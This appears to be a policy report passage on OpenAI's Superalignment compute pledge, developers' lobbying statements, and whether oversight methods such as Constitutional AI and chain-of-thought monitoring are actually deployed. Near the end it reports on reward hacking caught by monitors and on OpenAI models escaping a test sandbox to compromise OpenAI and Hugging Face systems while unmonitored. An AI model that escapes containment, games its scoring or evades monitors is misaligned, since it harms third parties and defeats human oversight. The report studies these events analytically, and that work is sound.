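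Five of the sources said that the shortage grew worse after the board crisis, while one said that the team had been short from the start. This affects how to judge the British update, which OpenAI published in October, about three weeks before the crisis. If the one source is right, OpenAI told the summit about its plan to give the team a fifth of its compute when the team was already going short. If the shortage began only with the crisis, the update may have described an honest plan that the company later abandoned.

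On the day Fortune published its report, OpenAI (2024) released an update for the next summit, in Seoul. The update listed ten practices that OpenAI said it actively used, which is more helpful to officials than a list of plans, but it mentioned neither Superalignment nor the 20%. OpenAI had told the previous summit about a four-year programme, and it did not tell this one that the team running it was gone. Its remark that safety work "has always happened across OpenAI" resembles its defence of the pledge two months later.

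By then, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had answered Leike with a statement of their own approach. Kahn read it as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future, more powerful models safe. This changed the kind of research as well as who would do it.

### The senators' question and OpenAI's answer

On 22 July 2024 five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman a letter with twelve questions (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to research on AI safety. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating instead. A footnote cited the Superalignment announcement and Fortune's report.

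Their wording differed from OpenAI's in two ways. It referred to "its computing resources" without a date, so the amount promised would grow with the company and was larger than anything OpenAI had committed to in writing. It also referred to "AI safety", which covers far more than the alignment of superintelligence, so the promise would be easier to keep.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on 31 July. NDTV reported that OpenAI would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years. In his letter, Kwon again limited the commitment to resources that OpenAI "had secured", and added that it "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". On 1 August Altman again left out the limit, posting that OpenAI had committed at least 20% of "the computing resources" to safety efforts across the entire company. Neither said how much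 compute OpenAI had used so far.

| Statement | 20% of what? | For what? |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, opening (July 2023) | Compute "secured to date" | "This effort", just after naming the new team |
| Announcement, later passage (July 2023) | Compute "secured to date", over four years | Superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing |
| British summit update (October 2023) | Compute "secured by June 2023" | "This effort", just after naming the new team |
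| Senators' question (July 2024) | "Its computing resources" | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's reply (July 2024) | Resources OpenAI "had secured", over several years | AI safety across the company |
| Altman's post (August 2024) | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company |

Kwon had a fair point about who would receive the compute. The original announcement included the remark about many teams, so Kahn and Shapira went too far in treating the pledge as a promise to one team. But the British update lacked that remark, which made it easy to read the pledge as they did.

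His point about purpose is much weaker. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence. It distinguished this from its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and its work on misuse, bias and disinformation. Under the 2024 wording, OpenAI could keep the promise by counting abuse monitoring and product testing that it would pay for anyway, without running any experiments on supervising systems more capable than people.

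### What 20% could amount to

Part of the confusion comes from the word "compute". If it means chips, setting aside a fifth of the 2023 chips for four years provides 20% of mid-2023 capacity each year. But it can also mean a quantity that researchers use up, such as the work all those chips can do in a year. A fifth of that quantity, spread evenly over four years, is only 5% of mid-2023 capacity a year.

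The gap widens as OpenAI's capacity grows. Suppose, for illustration, that capacity starts at C and doubles every year, reaching 8C in the fourth year. An allowance of 0.05C a year would be 5% of the company's capacity in the first year but about 0.6% in the fourth. The table gives the share of each year's total capacity under three interpretations, the last of which fits the senators' wording and Altman's.

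| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's mid-2023 capacity, spread over four years | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| A fifth of mid-2023 capacity, every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| A fifth of OpenAI's current capacity, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Over the four years, the most generous interpretation requires fifteen times as much compute as the narrowest, and faster growth would make the difference larger. A senator who heard "20% of the computing resources" and an OpenAI accountant who applied the narrowest interpretation could both believe the company was keeping its promise while having very different amounts in mind.

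The arithmetic also limits what Fortune's report proves. On an even schedule of 5% a year, the team would have received about 4% of mid-2023 capacity in the little over ten months it existed, so "never close to 20%" would have been true even if OpenAI had kept to that schedule. The refused requests and the lack of any agreed method of calculation are stronger evidence against the company. OpenAI could also have left most of the compute to the final year. If it had provided 1% of mid-2023 capacity in each of the first three years, it would have had to provide the remaining 17% in the fourth. On the doubling assumption, that is about 2% of what the company would then have. The four years run until July 2027, so on this schedule nobody could have shown a breach in 2024.

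### How much the team received

The most specific figure comes from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to the business newsletter Tech Brew, they reported that the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) described the investigation as drawing on memos by OpenAI staff. If the percentage counts chips, the team's share of computing power was even lower, because older chips do less work.

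A share of 1% to 2% in the team's first year is well below the 5% it would have received under an even schedule. Even if OpenAI's total capacity had doubled by the time the team closed, the team would have received 2.5% under an even schedule. The figure fits only a back-loaded schedule, which OpenAI has not publicly described. The New Yorker's figure also agrees with what Kahn's sources told him two years earlier, although the two accounts may share sources.

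Sworn testimony has added little. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Courthouse News reported her saying that she left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI disbanded two safety teams. The Mendocino Voice (2026) identified one of them as Superalignment and reported that she learned at the end of 2024 that it would close, which conflicts with the reports from May 2024. The verdict does not settle the question of compute either, since the jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026).

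OpenAI does not appear to have published any account of how much of the promised compute it has used. The pledge is easy to confuse with a more recent 20% figure. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that a new monitoring system increases the compute needed for OpenAI's riskiest work by about 20%. OpenAI introduced the system after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The increase applies to some of OpenAI's current work, while the pledge concerned a fixed quantity of compute from 2023.

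Under the 2024 wording, however, OpenAI could count the extra compute used for monitoring towards the pledge, even though it adopted this security measure for its own protection three years after making the pledge. If OpenAI's capacity doubles each year, an eighth of its capacity in the fourth year equals its entire capacity in the first. If the company monitored that much work for a year, and monitoring added 20% to the compute the work required, the extra compute would be enough to fulfil the whole pledge on its narrowest interpretation.

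In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Auditing a spending promise is a different job, but assessors with that kind of access could conceivably do it if OpenAI let them see its compute budgets.

### Does the case meet the four-part test?

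The British update clearly meets only the first part of the test. OpenAI cited its research to a public body, but it cited only a programme and a budget, with no results yet.

The second part of the question is whether OpenAI cited the research in support of lighter rules. The update contains no argument against legislation. It describes at length a framework that OpenAI would write and apply itself, and it twice calls the understanding of catastrophic risk "nascent". OpenAI used that word to explain why it would keep revising its own risk assessments, though critics such as Yew and Judge treat it as a way to make law look premature. A critic could reply that governments were then choosing between voluntary commitments and law, so a favourable report on the commitments amounted to advocacy for them. That reply has some force, but by the same reasoning every progress report would be lobbying,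 including an honest one from a company that wanted regulation. This document alone does not show that OpenAI used the research to argue for lighter rules, and what it asked for in its other submissions is better evidence of its aims.

Whether the third part holds depends on what the update implied. OpenAI said plainly in it that no adequate method existed for supervising superintelligent systems, so the update did not imply that one was in use. The claim that the team's work belonged to existing risk reduction for new systems was mildly overstated. The main problem is the compute allocation that the update implied. If the accounts in Fortune and The New Yorker are accurate, the team was receiving far less support than a reader of the update would have expected. But the test is about methods, so this counts as a failure of the third part only if a research budget is treated like a method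 in use. That seems reasonable, because officials who hear about unfinished research can judge little except its aims and resources. Even then, the October statement was misleading when OpenAI made it only if the shortage had already begun, and only one anonymous source says it had.

Kwon's letter to the senators was a separate claim and has to be judged separately. He told a public body that OpenAI was upholding the pledge, but the senators were asking about the company's conduct, not a bill, so the second part is again not shown. No one outside the company can judge the third part either, because the promise covers all safety work and OpenAI has published no accounts, which makes it nearly impossible to check.

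The fourth part, reliance, is not shown without a British minute, speech or policy paper that gives OpenAI's programme as a reason to hold back from legislation. In Washington, the evidence suggests that lawmakers were suspicious of OpenAI. The senators cited the British update once, when they asked what OpenAI had learned from monitoring its released models. In another letter to Altman, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote that OpenAI appeared to be putting commercial success ahead of transparency and safety.

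American officials gave some credit to voluntary promises in general. Schatz and his colleagues called the companies' commitments to the White House "an important step" towards public trust, and ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* reported that the White House had largely relied on such commitments in the absence of new laws. But the article said Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive law that year because attention in Washington was shifting to the 2024 election. Neither text connects the lack of legislation to Superalignment.

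The Center for AI Policy, which was urging Congress to require safe AI, welcomed the senators' letter and used the occasion to call for comprehensive AI safety legislation. The dispute, which was partly about OpenAI's compute pledge, thus helped the case for a law.

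## What have developers said about oversight research when asking for lighter or stricter rules?

OpenAI described its Superalignment programme to governments without asking them for any particular law. Other submissions and testimony are more revealing, because the speaker was often trying to change a bill. In these statements, made from 2023 to 2026, developers cited safety research as evidence that they were careful, or to argue either that the science was too young for detailed rules or that unsolved problems made rules necessary. They rarely mentioned scalable oversight. When Anthropic and OpenAI cited a specific oversight method, they were asking for stricter rules. They gave other reasons for wanting lighter rules, such as the immaturity of the whole field or the claim that Congress should act instead of a state.

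### Oversight methods as proof of diligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, presented Constitutional AI as part of Anthropic's research and said that its new model, Claude 2, "puts many of these safety innovations into practice". He said that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI systems could help people misuse biology. They found that the systems could supply some steps that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, though "incompletely and unreliably". Anthropic then used Constitutional AI to make its models less likely to answer harmful requests for information. This was a modest claim about a product already on the market. Amodei did not say how much less likely such answers had become, so senators could not tell from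 his testimony how much protection the method gave.

Amodei asked for heavier regulation than the companies had accepted. Seven of them had just made voluntary commitments to the White House, and some, including Anthropic, had promised to test their models for dangerous abilities. He wanted Congress to require tests for all models, during training and before release, and to have any model that failed withheld. He accepted that this could slow AI development substantially and that the slowdown might be necessary. This case therefore does not meet the second part of the four-part test, that the developer cited research in support of lighter rules.

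Amodei also cited safety research when explaining why a company that feared AI should build it. He said, in part, that working on the most advanced models put Anthropic in a strong position to develop safety techniques. This is an argument against giving up the technology altogether, so a senator could agree to Amodei's tests and still come away less willing to consider a ban, the kind of rule Ochigame thought companies resist most.

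Three years later OpenAI cited chain-of-thought monitoring in a similar way. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, published the policy paper *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* on 9 September 2026. Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI monitored the full course of GPT-6 Astra's work, including its chains of thought, and required an alignment test before wider internal use. He added that technical work inside individual companies "will not be enough" and asked Congress for mandatory national regulation. He argued that developers "should be required to monitor" for misaligned behaviour and to show that their safeguards work.

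OpenAI was asking for a law that would require every leading developer to do something close to what OpenAI said it already did. This makes its claim to monitor its models somewhat more believable, because the request would be risky for a company that was not really doing so. But Lehane did not say what would count as effective monitoring, and a weak definition would make the requirement easy to meet.

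OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, prepared for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, is closer to what critics have in mind. It discussed at length outside testing, security and the company's Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI could release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower. It covered alignment research in part of one sentence, which described teams that "ensure the safety, robustness and reliability" of OpenAI's models and also research "scalable, trustworthy AI systems". It did not name a method or separate work on current products from work on future ones, so an official could not have checked whether any particular method was in use. OpenAI's earlier *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted to a US telecommunications agency, had at least distinguished the practices the company applied to its current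 services from those it planned for later ones. The Paris update offered officials reassurance but did not request any rule.

### A young science as a reason to wait

In a 2023 comment that Yew and Judge quote, OpenAI called the science of AI risk evaluations "nascent" and encouraged government work on better evaluations. In its comment to the telecommunications agency that year, OpenAI suggested that future models with significant risks might need registration and licensing, according to Search Engine Journal.

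Under SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety and security protocols, which are plans for preventing catastrophes. The state could have sued a developer whose protocol fell short even if no harm had occurred, and a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if legislators removed the agency and most of the state's power to enforce the rules before harm occurred.

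Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices well enough for the state to impose them. It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that calls for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. Anthropic's leaders had worked on the policy for months, yet they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic wrote that a state agency with no experience building such models could easily be wrong about which precautions work, and that companies would then be bound by its mistakes.

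In the same letter Anthropic called this policy "an effective means" of managing risk. Yew and Judge warn about treating a company's framework as good enough to rely on but too immature for the state to enforce. Under Anthropic's proposal, companies would choose their own precautions, but the law would require them to publish a protocol and would punish false statements about it. If a catastrophe occurred, courts would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

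Anthropic justified this liability by arguing that AI systems "can in principle be trained" to avoid destructive behaviour, so the people who train them have a duty to take reasonable measures. A laptop manufacturer, by contrast, cannot stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack. On this reasoning, progress in controlling AI strengthens the case for holding developers responsible, whereas critics expect oversight research to have the opposite effect on lawmakers.

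Liability after a catastrophe has a serious weakness, though, because a company might be unable to pay for the harm, which the bill defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If the company expects bankruptcy to limit its losses, it has less reason to spend money on prevention. Anthropic was right that regulators might choose the wrong precautions, but a legislature could let them revise their requirements often instead of waiting for a disaster.

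The request is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's testimony a year earlier. He told senators that the science of testing AI systems was "in its infancy", but he still wanted the government to fund better measurement and require models to pass tests before release. In 2024 Anthropic started from much the same premise and concluded that the state should mostly hold back until harm occurred. Part of the difference may be that Amodei wanted NIST, the federal standards body, to oversee testing, while California proposed a new agency without that experience. But Anthropic also objected to the kind of rule, writing that a new field needed experimentation and "not prescriptive enforcement".

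California's legislators accepted much of the argument. By 21 August they had dropped the Frontier Model Division and greatly narrowed enforcement before harm occurs. In a second letter, to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal, and judged that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Of all the statements discussed here, Anthropic's July letter is the most likely to have changed a legal text. However, many others also criticized the bill, and the letter cited Anthropic's experience with a safety framework, not a method for supervising AI.

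In the August letter, Anthropic said the immaturity of AI safety was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", but that it also made it more valuable to push companies to invest in safety science, which Anthropic listed among the bill's main benefits. Yew and Judge open their paper with the first half of this passage, as an example of companies using technical arguments to shape regulation. The letter supports their case less well than the quotation suggests. They quote the second half later without explaining that it was an argument for the bill, and they apply the remark to the science of evaluations, although Anthropic was writing about AI safety as a whole.

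Anthropic wrote that prescriptive rules could make more sense in perhaps "as little as 2-3 years", once best practices were better established. The early end of that range was August 2026. Outsiders can hold the company to this forecast, but Anthropic did not say what evidence would show that the practices were ready. When it later endorsed SB 53, another Californian bill by the same senator, it still preferred disclosure requirements to "prescriptive technical mandates".

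### Opposition that did not need research

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 outright and cited no oversight research. OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. It argued that the federal government should set rules for the most advanced models because those rules affect national security, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

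Sam Altman went further at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, where he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry (Lima-Strong, 2025, in *Transcript*). Asked about a more limited plan for NIST to set standards, he said, "I don't think we need it," but allowed that it could be helpful. In Lima-Strong's summary, the industry's main theme was competition with China, and none of Altman's arguments relied on a method for supervising AI.

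Companies evidently do not need to cite safety research to resist regulation. A developer that can appeal to national security or the race with China has little reason to explain how it supervises its models, and a legislator persuaded by those appeals may never ask. This makes it harder to blame oversight research for the absence of a law.

Sixteen months after Altman's testimony, Lehane was asking for mandatory national rules and endorsing state bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse. He attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities" and did not say that any oversight method had failed or succeeded. If his explanation is sincere, OpenAI changed its position because the models had become more powerful, and the state of oversight research had little influence.

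### Unsolved problems as a reason to regulate

Developers have also told lawmakers that they cannot yet fully control or measure what they build. In 2023 Amodei said strict standards might slow the industry down, given "the current difficulty of controlling AI systems." He thought standards could also encourage innovation in safety, as companies competed to be the first to meet them, and he did not conclude that Congress should wait for researchers to solve the problem.

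Similar admissions came up at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified under oath, but SpaceXAI, which was also subpoenaed, did not attend, according to RTTNews (2026). The council also heard from former researchers at the companies. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, called for more transparency and slower development.

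Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked the companies to promise not to release any model that failed either an internal test or an assessment by outsiders they had not chosen. According to ABC Color, OpenAI's witness, Morgan Dwyer, replied that the company would not release models it did not consider safe. She added that outside parties and the American and British governments helped with its evaluations, and that it had delayed releases before and would do so again if necessary. As reported, her answer left OpenAI to decide what is safe, while the promise Menin wanted would have taken some of that decision away from the company.

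But later in the hearing Dwyer acknowledged that voluntary commitments and self-regulation are not enough to guarantee that AI is safe, and said OpenAI supports specific regulation of the most advanced models. This is evidence against the charge of safety-washing, because a witness who wanted the council to trust OpenAI's safety work in place of a law would have had no reason to say it.

Google's witness, Alice Friend, said the science is not yet rigorous enough to give precise probabilities for certain catastrophic risks. Anthropic had used a similar point in 2024 to argue against enforcement before harm occurs, but Friend backed a comprehensive federal framework. Anthropic's witness, Logan Graham, said the company had worked on quantifying risks for four years and publishes its views on how likely certain threats are. Shane Cahill of Meta described a layered safety system and, when asked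 about quantifying the risks, said he did not want to be imprecise.

The council could have accepted Friend's point and still adopted Menin's proposal. A rule that holds back a model after it fails an agreed test would not need the precise probabilities that a limit on the chance of catastrophe would require. Choosing the test would be difficult, but developers already use tests of this kind to make their own release decisions.

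### How often does oversight research come up?

Two further policy papers complete the record for 2026. On 3 June OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda covering subjects from child safety to energy. On 15 July Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, set out what the company wanted from states and Congress. The table lists these papers with the other statements. It is a selection of well-known documents, not a representative sample, so its totals are not a reliable measure of lobbying as a whole. Most of the entries are from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google and Meta appear only in connection with New York.

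| Date | Speaker | Audience | Oversight research cited | Rule requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | A public request for comment | None in the passages that Yew and Judge quote | Government work on better risk evaluations |
| 25 July 2023 | Amodei, Anthropic | US Senate subcommittee | Constitutional AI | Mandatory tests before release |
| 23 July 2024 | Anthropic | California Assembly committee | General mention of "steerability", no method | SB 1047 without most enforcement before harm |
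| 21 August 2024 | Anthropic | Governor of California | None | Adaptable rules; cautiously favourable to SB 1047 |
| 21 August 2024 | OpenAI | Senator Wiener | None | Federal rules instead of SB 1047 |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Paris AI summit | General mention of alignment, no method | None |
| 8 May 2025 | Altman, OpenAI | US Senate committee | None in Lima-Strong's summary | No mandatory vetting before release |
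| 3 June 2026 | OpenAI | Policymakers in general | None | Federal evaluations, with pre-emption of state laws |
| 15 July 2026 | Lehane, OpenAI | States and Congress | None | Audits, incident reports and one national standard |
| 9 September 2026 | Lehane, OpenAI | Congress and states | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Mandatory national rules, including monitoring |
| 5 October 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | New York City Council | None in the two press accounts | Regulation of the most advanced models (OpenAI); federal framework (Google) |

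Eight of these entries come from complete documents. The other three, for the 2023 comment and the two hearings, depend on what someone else chose to quote or report. In all eight documents, the company discussed evaluations or safety frameworks. However, OpenAI mentioned evaluations only in passing in its 2024 letter, and in its June and July 2026 documents it treated them mainly as something the law should require. In five of the eight, the company described its own evaluations or framework as a sign that it was careful. The company named a method of scalable oversight in only two.

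Counting the word "oversight" would give a different and misleading result, because the word doesn't always refer to research. OpenAI used it in the Paris update for committees that approve releases, and in June 2026 for the enforcement of child-safety laws. In July Lehane wrote about "democratic oversight" of AI, and he used "alignment" to mean agreement between democratic governments.

Two shorter examples from OpenAI fit the same pattern. Its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) begins with how to evaluate and audit what models can do. In a comment on open model weights, the numbers needed to run a model independently, OpenAI described its Preparedness Framework as "a science-based approach" to catastrophic risk.

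One likely reason is that evaluations are easier to write into a rule. A law can require a developer to add safeguards when a model passes a certain threshold on a test. An experiment in which a weaker judge follows a debate between two models does not provide such a threshold. Yew and Judge therefore had good reason to concentrate on evaluations. These documents offer little support for the narrower charge that companies cite scalable oversight to obtain lighter rules.

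In a 2021 response to a draft of the EU's AI Act, which Yew and Judge also discuss, Google presented a technical method as a reason to relax a particular legal duty. It urged the EU to give priority to privacy technologies such as federated learning, which trains a model on people's own devices without collecting their data in one place. It argued that developers using these techniques could not always show that they met the draft's requirements for datasets, or give officials direct access to the data. The final Act contains no explicit exemption for the techniques. None of the eight documents contains a comparable request for scalable oversight, in which a developer would ask legislators to drop a requirement for human review because an AI critic could do the reviewing.

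### A purchase by the European Parliament

Yew and Judge cite praise of Constitutional AI from the European Parliament's archive unit, which was choosing a search tool. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that the Parliament would use its technology to open over two million official documents to the public (Euronews, 2024). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) obtained the unit's papers through a request for documents. According to ICCL's *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025), the praise was a claim that Constitutional AI "ensures" that the tool's answers respect the values of the United Nations' human rights declaration. The Parliament told the ICCL that it had no direct contract for Claude, which it used through Amazon's cloud service, with the European Commission as intermediary.

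The unit's claim was still too strong. Training a model on written principles makes some answers more likely and others less likely, but does not check each answer afterwards. Amodei had told the Senate only that the method made harmful answers "less likely". Anthropic was less careful in its marketing. Its page about the project, *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude*, listed Constitutional AI as a feature "ensuring trustworthy and controlled use" of the technology. It is not known whether the archive unit took its wording from Anthropic.

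The overstatement may have affected how the Parliament handled the tool's risks. When asked to consider whether the tool would process personal data, the unit answered that Claude's training was meant to prevent this. The ICCL says that the Parliament carried out neither a risk assessment nor a data protection impact assessment. It also says that Claude could not correctly name the first president of the European Commission in a trial of thirty questions. The ICCL is a campaigning organisation and its account is hostile, but it quotes the documents directly. If the account is accurate, a public body relied on an oversight method when it should have investigated the risks itself.

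This meets the reliance part of the four-part test better than most of the statements to legislators do. It fails the other parts because Anthropic was selling a service, not asking for lighter rules, and nobody disputes that it trained Claude with Constitutional AI. Members of the Parliament were less trusting at a committee hearing on 14 July 2026, where they pressed Anthropic's representative on the security of the company's products, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

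### Do companies use alarm to get the rules they want?

Other critics make the opposite accusation, that companies exaggerate the dangers of AI, or at least advertise them, to get rules that suit them. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the large companies were using safety to build a "moat" against competitors. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of threats to humanity distracts from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war. Kokotajlo feared that such talk would use up the public's will to act without producing anything useful. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models.

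The companies' requests fit poorly with the idea that they want regulation to protect them from smaller competitors. Anthropic accepted the $100 million threshold in SB 1047 and noted that the bill would affect companies like itself while largely exempting smaller ones. Lehane wanted the requirements to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. Rolfes's version of the argument is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on a bill passing. He expects investors and chip suppliers to prefer companies that look safe. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

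Some requests closely match the companies' interests. The first of Amodei's three recommendations to the Senate was to secure the supply of chips and AI models against foreign rivals, so that the United States could "maintain its lead". This would protect Anthropic from theft and from some of its competitors. The recommendation may have been right on security grounds, but a senator had reason to seek advice on it from people with no stake in the outcome.

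The choice of evaluators is a more serious concern. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead CAISI, the federal centre that tests advanced AI models, told the Associated Press that companies were promising to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, not calling for more oversight by that agency. A developer that does both can pass its audits without being safe. Stosz now works for an organisation that evaluates models, so he has an interest too.

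OpenAI's policy papers contradict part of what Stosz said. In June 2026 the company asked Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models, and in July Lehane called for strengthening the agency. He did not mention CAISI in his September paper, which may explain Stosz's complaint. In that paper he endorsed two California bills that would limit a developer's freedom to choose a friendly auditor, one by creating a process for approving independent assessors and the other by setting independence rules for AI auditors. The legislature had already passed both bills, so OpenAI's endorsement could influence only the governor's decision.

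Requests for federal pre-emption are the strongest evidence for the charge of regulatory capture. In 2024 OpenAI asked California to leave regulation of the most advanced models to Congress, which had passed no comparable law. OpenAI's letter praised federal bills that it said would support the government's AI safety institute, widen access to research resources and improve AI education. None of these aims imposes a duty on developers. On the same day, Anthropic told Newsom that federal rules might be best in theory, but it feared Congress would not act in time. If OpenAI had got what it asked for, Californian developers would have had no binding rule of this kind for as long as Congress did nothing.

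OpenAI's position in 2026 was more demanding. It supported safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and wanted Congress to displace state laws on the same risks only once "a comprehensive federal framework" was in place. In July, Lehane warned against a "patchwork" of state rules and argued that states should not conduct highly technical reviews. In September, he did not mention pre-emption, backed further state bills, and argued that rules could change over time and still be consistent.

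Whether pre-emption would weaken regulation depends on the federal law that comes with it. The three states' laws together require developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. A federal law with the same duties and an agency able to enforce them would extend that protection to the whole country, while a weaker law would reduce it in those three states. Even under a strong federal law, states could no longer add duties when a new model exposed a gap, and developers would have to persuade only one legislature to leave it open.

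## Do developers use the oversight methods they publish?

Amodei told the US Senate that Anthropic had trained its models with Constitutional AI, and Lehane told Congress that OpenAI monitored GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought. The evidence supports both claims, although most of it comes from the companies themselves. But OpenAI had begun monitoring all of Astra's tool use only about a month before Lehane wrote. There is less evidence that developers use the other oversight methods, and some may never have been used outside experiments.

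Companies occasionally admit that they did not use a method, as OpenAI did about one set of tests in 2026. More often, a company publishes an experiment and outsiders hear nothing further. The lack of public evidence that the company uses the method does not show that it doesn't. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gave several reasons for such silence. Publishing a safety method that also improves products could help competitors, publication could affect national security, and researchers may not want to write a paper.

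### From experiment to product

Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about improving human feedback, a category that includes AI feedback, debate and weak-to-strong experiments. The team judged AI feedback, of which Constitutional AI is one form, reasonably effective at stopping chatbots from giving offensive answers. They thought debate, which researchers had proposed six years earlier, was still too undeveloped to help with deployed systems. They described the weak-to-strong work as trial experiments that simulate a future in which people supervise superhuman models.

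Incentives explain much of this. AI feedback protects a company's reputation now by preventing embarrassing answers, while debate would mainly help with future work that people cannot judge. But the number of papers on a method is a poor guide to its use. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling models that might be misaligned, the category closest to monitoring, but two years later OpenAI was monitoring much of its internal work.

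OpenAI uses methods that closely resemble two others. With rule-based rewards, a model scores answers against written rules during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "graders" that score how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, but does not explain whether they apply written rules. Auto-review, a mode in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, resembles AI-written critiques. A second model examines any action that needs special permission, then either blocks it or asks the user to confirm it, according to OpenAI's technical report on the same incident. Like a critique, this warns a person before a decision, but it judges a proposed action rather than helping a rater mark a finished answer, as the critiques in the research do.

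Chain-of-thought monitoring is the method that has most clearly gone from demonstration to use. In early 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed that OpenAI's GPT-4o could monitor the reasoning of a stronger OpenAI model, o3-mini, and detect reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored to earn credit. Monitoring the reasoning could work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs. By 18 November 2026, the date of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was monitoring its most advanced models in most settings.

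Outsiders have done little to check whether developers use the oversight methods they publish. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, inspected OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company in the summer of 2026. The fullest outside assessment of automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that do safety research, is *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a theoretical paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute.

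| Method | What researchers demonstrated | Use in practice | Who has checked | Date of evidence on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback and Constitutional AI | A model can judge answers against written principles | Anthropic trained its models this way | Delaney and colleagues, from published papers | 2023–2024 |
| Rule-based rewards | A model can score answers against written rules | Unclear; OpenAI uses similar graders | OpenAI only | August 2026 |
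| AI-written critiques | A model can point out faults in another's work | A relative, auto-review, runs in Codex | OpenAI only, in preliminary tests | August 2026 |
| Debate | Opposing arguments can help a badly informed judge | Too early for deployed systems | Delaney and colleagues, from published papers | 2024 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A strong model can surpass its weaker supervisor | Trial experiments | Delaney and colleagues, from published papers | 2024 |
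| Chain-of-thought monitoring | A weaker model can catch a stronger one cheating | OpenAI: most settings, including all internal deployments with tools | METR and Redwood Research, for the system up to 21 July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Automated alignment researchers | Agents can do parts of the research | Agents assist; people judge what the results mean | Bowkis and colleagues, by argument and not inspection | 2026 |

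The entries for debate and weak-to-strong training are two years old, so they do not establish that companies avoid these methods now.

### Which work did OpenAI monitor?

During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the environment meant to contain them and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged in its August account that its chain-of-thought monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident."

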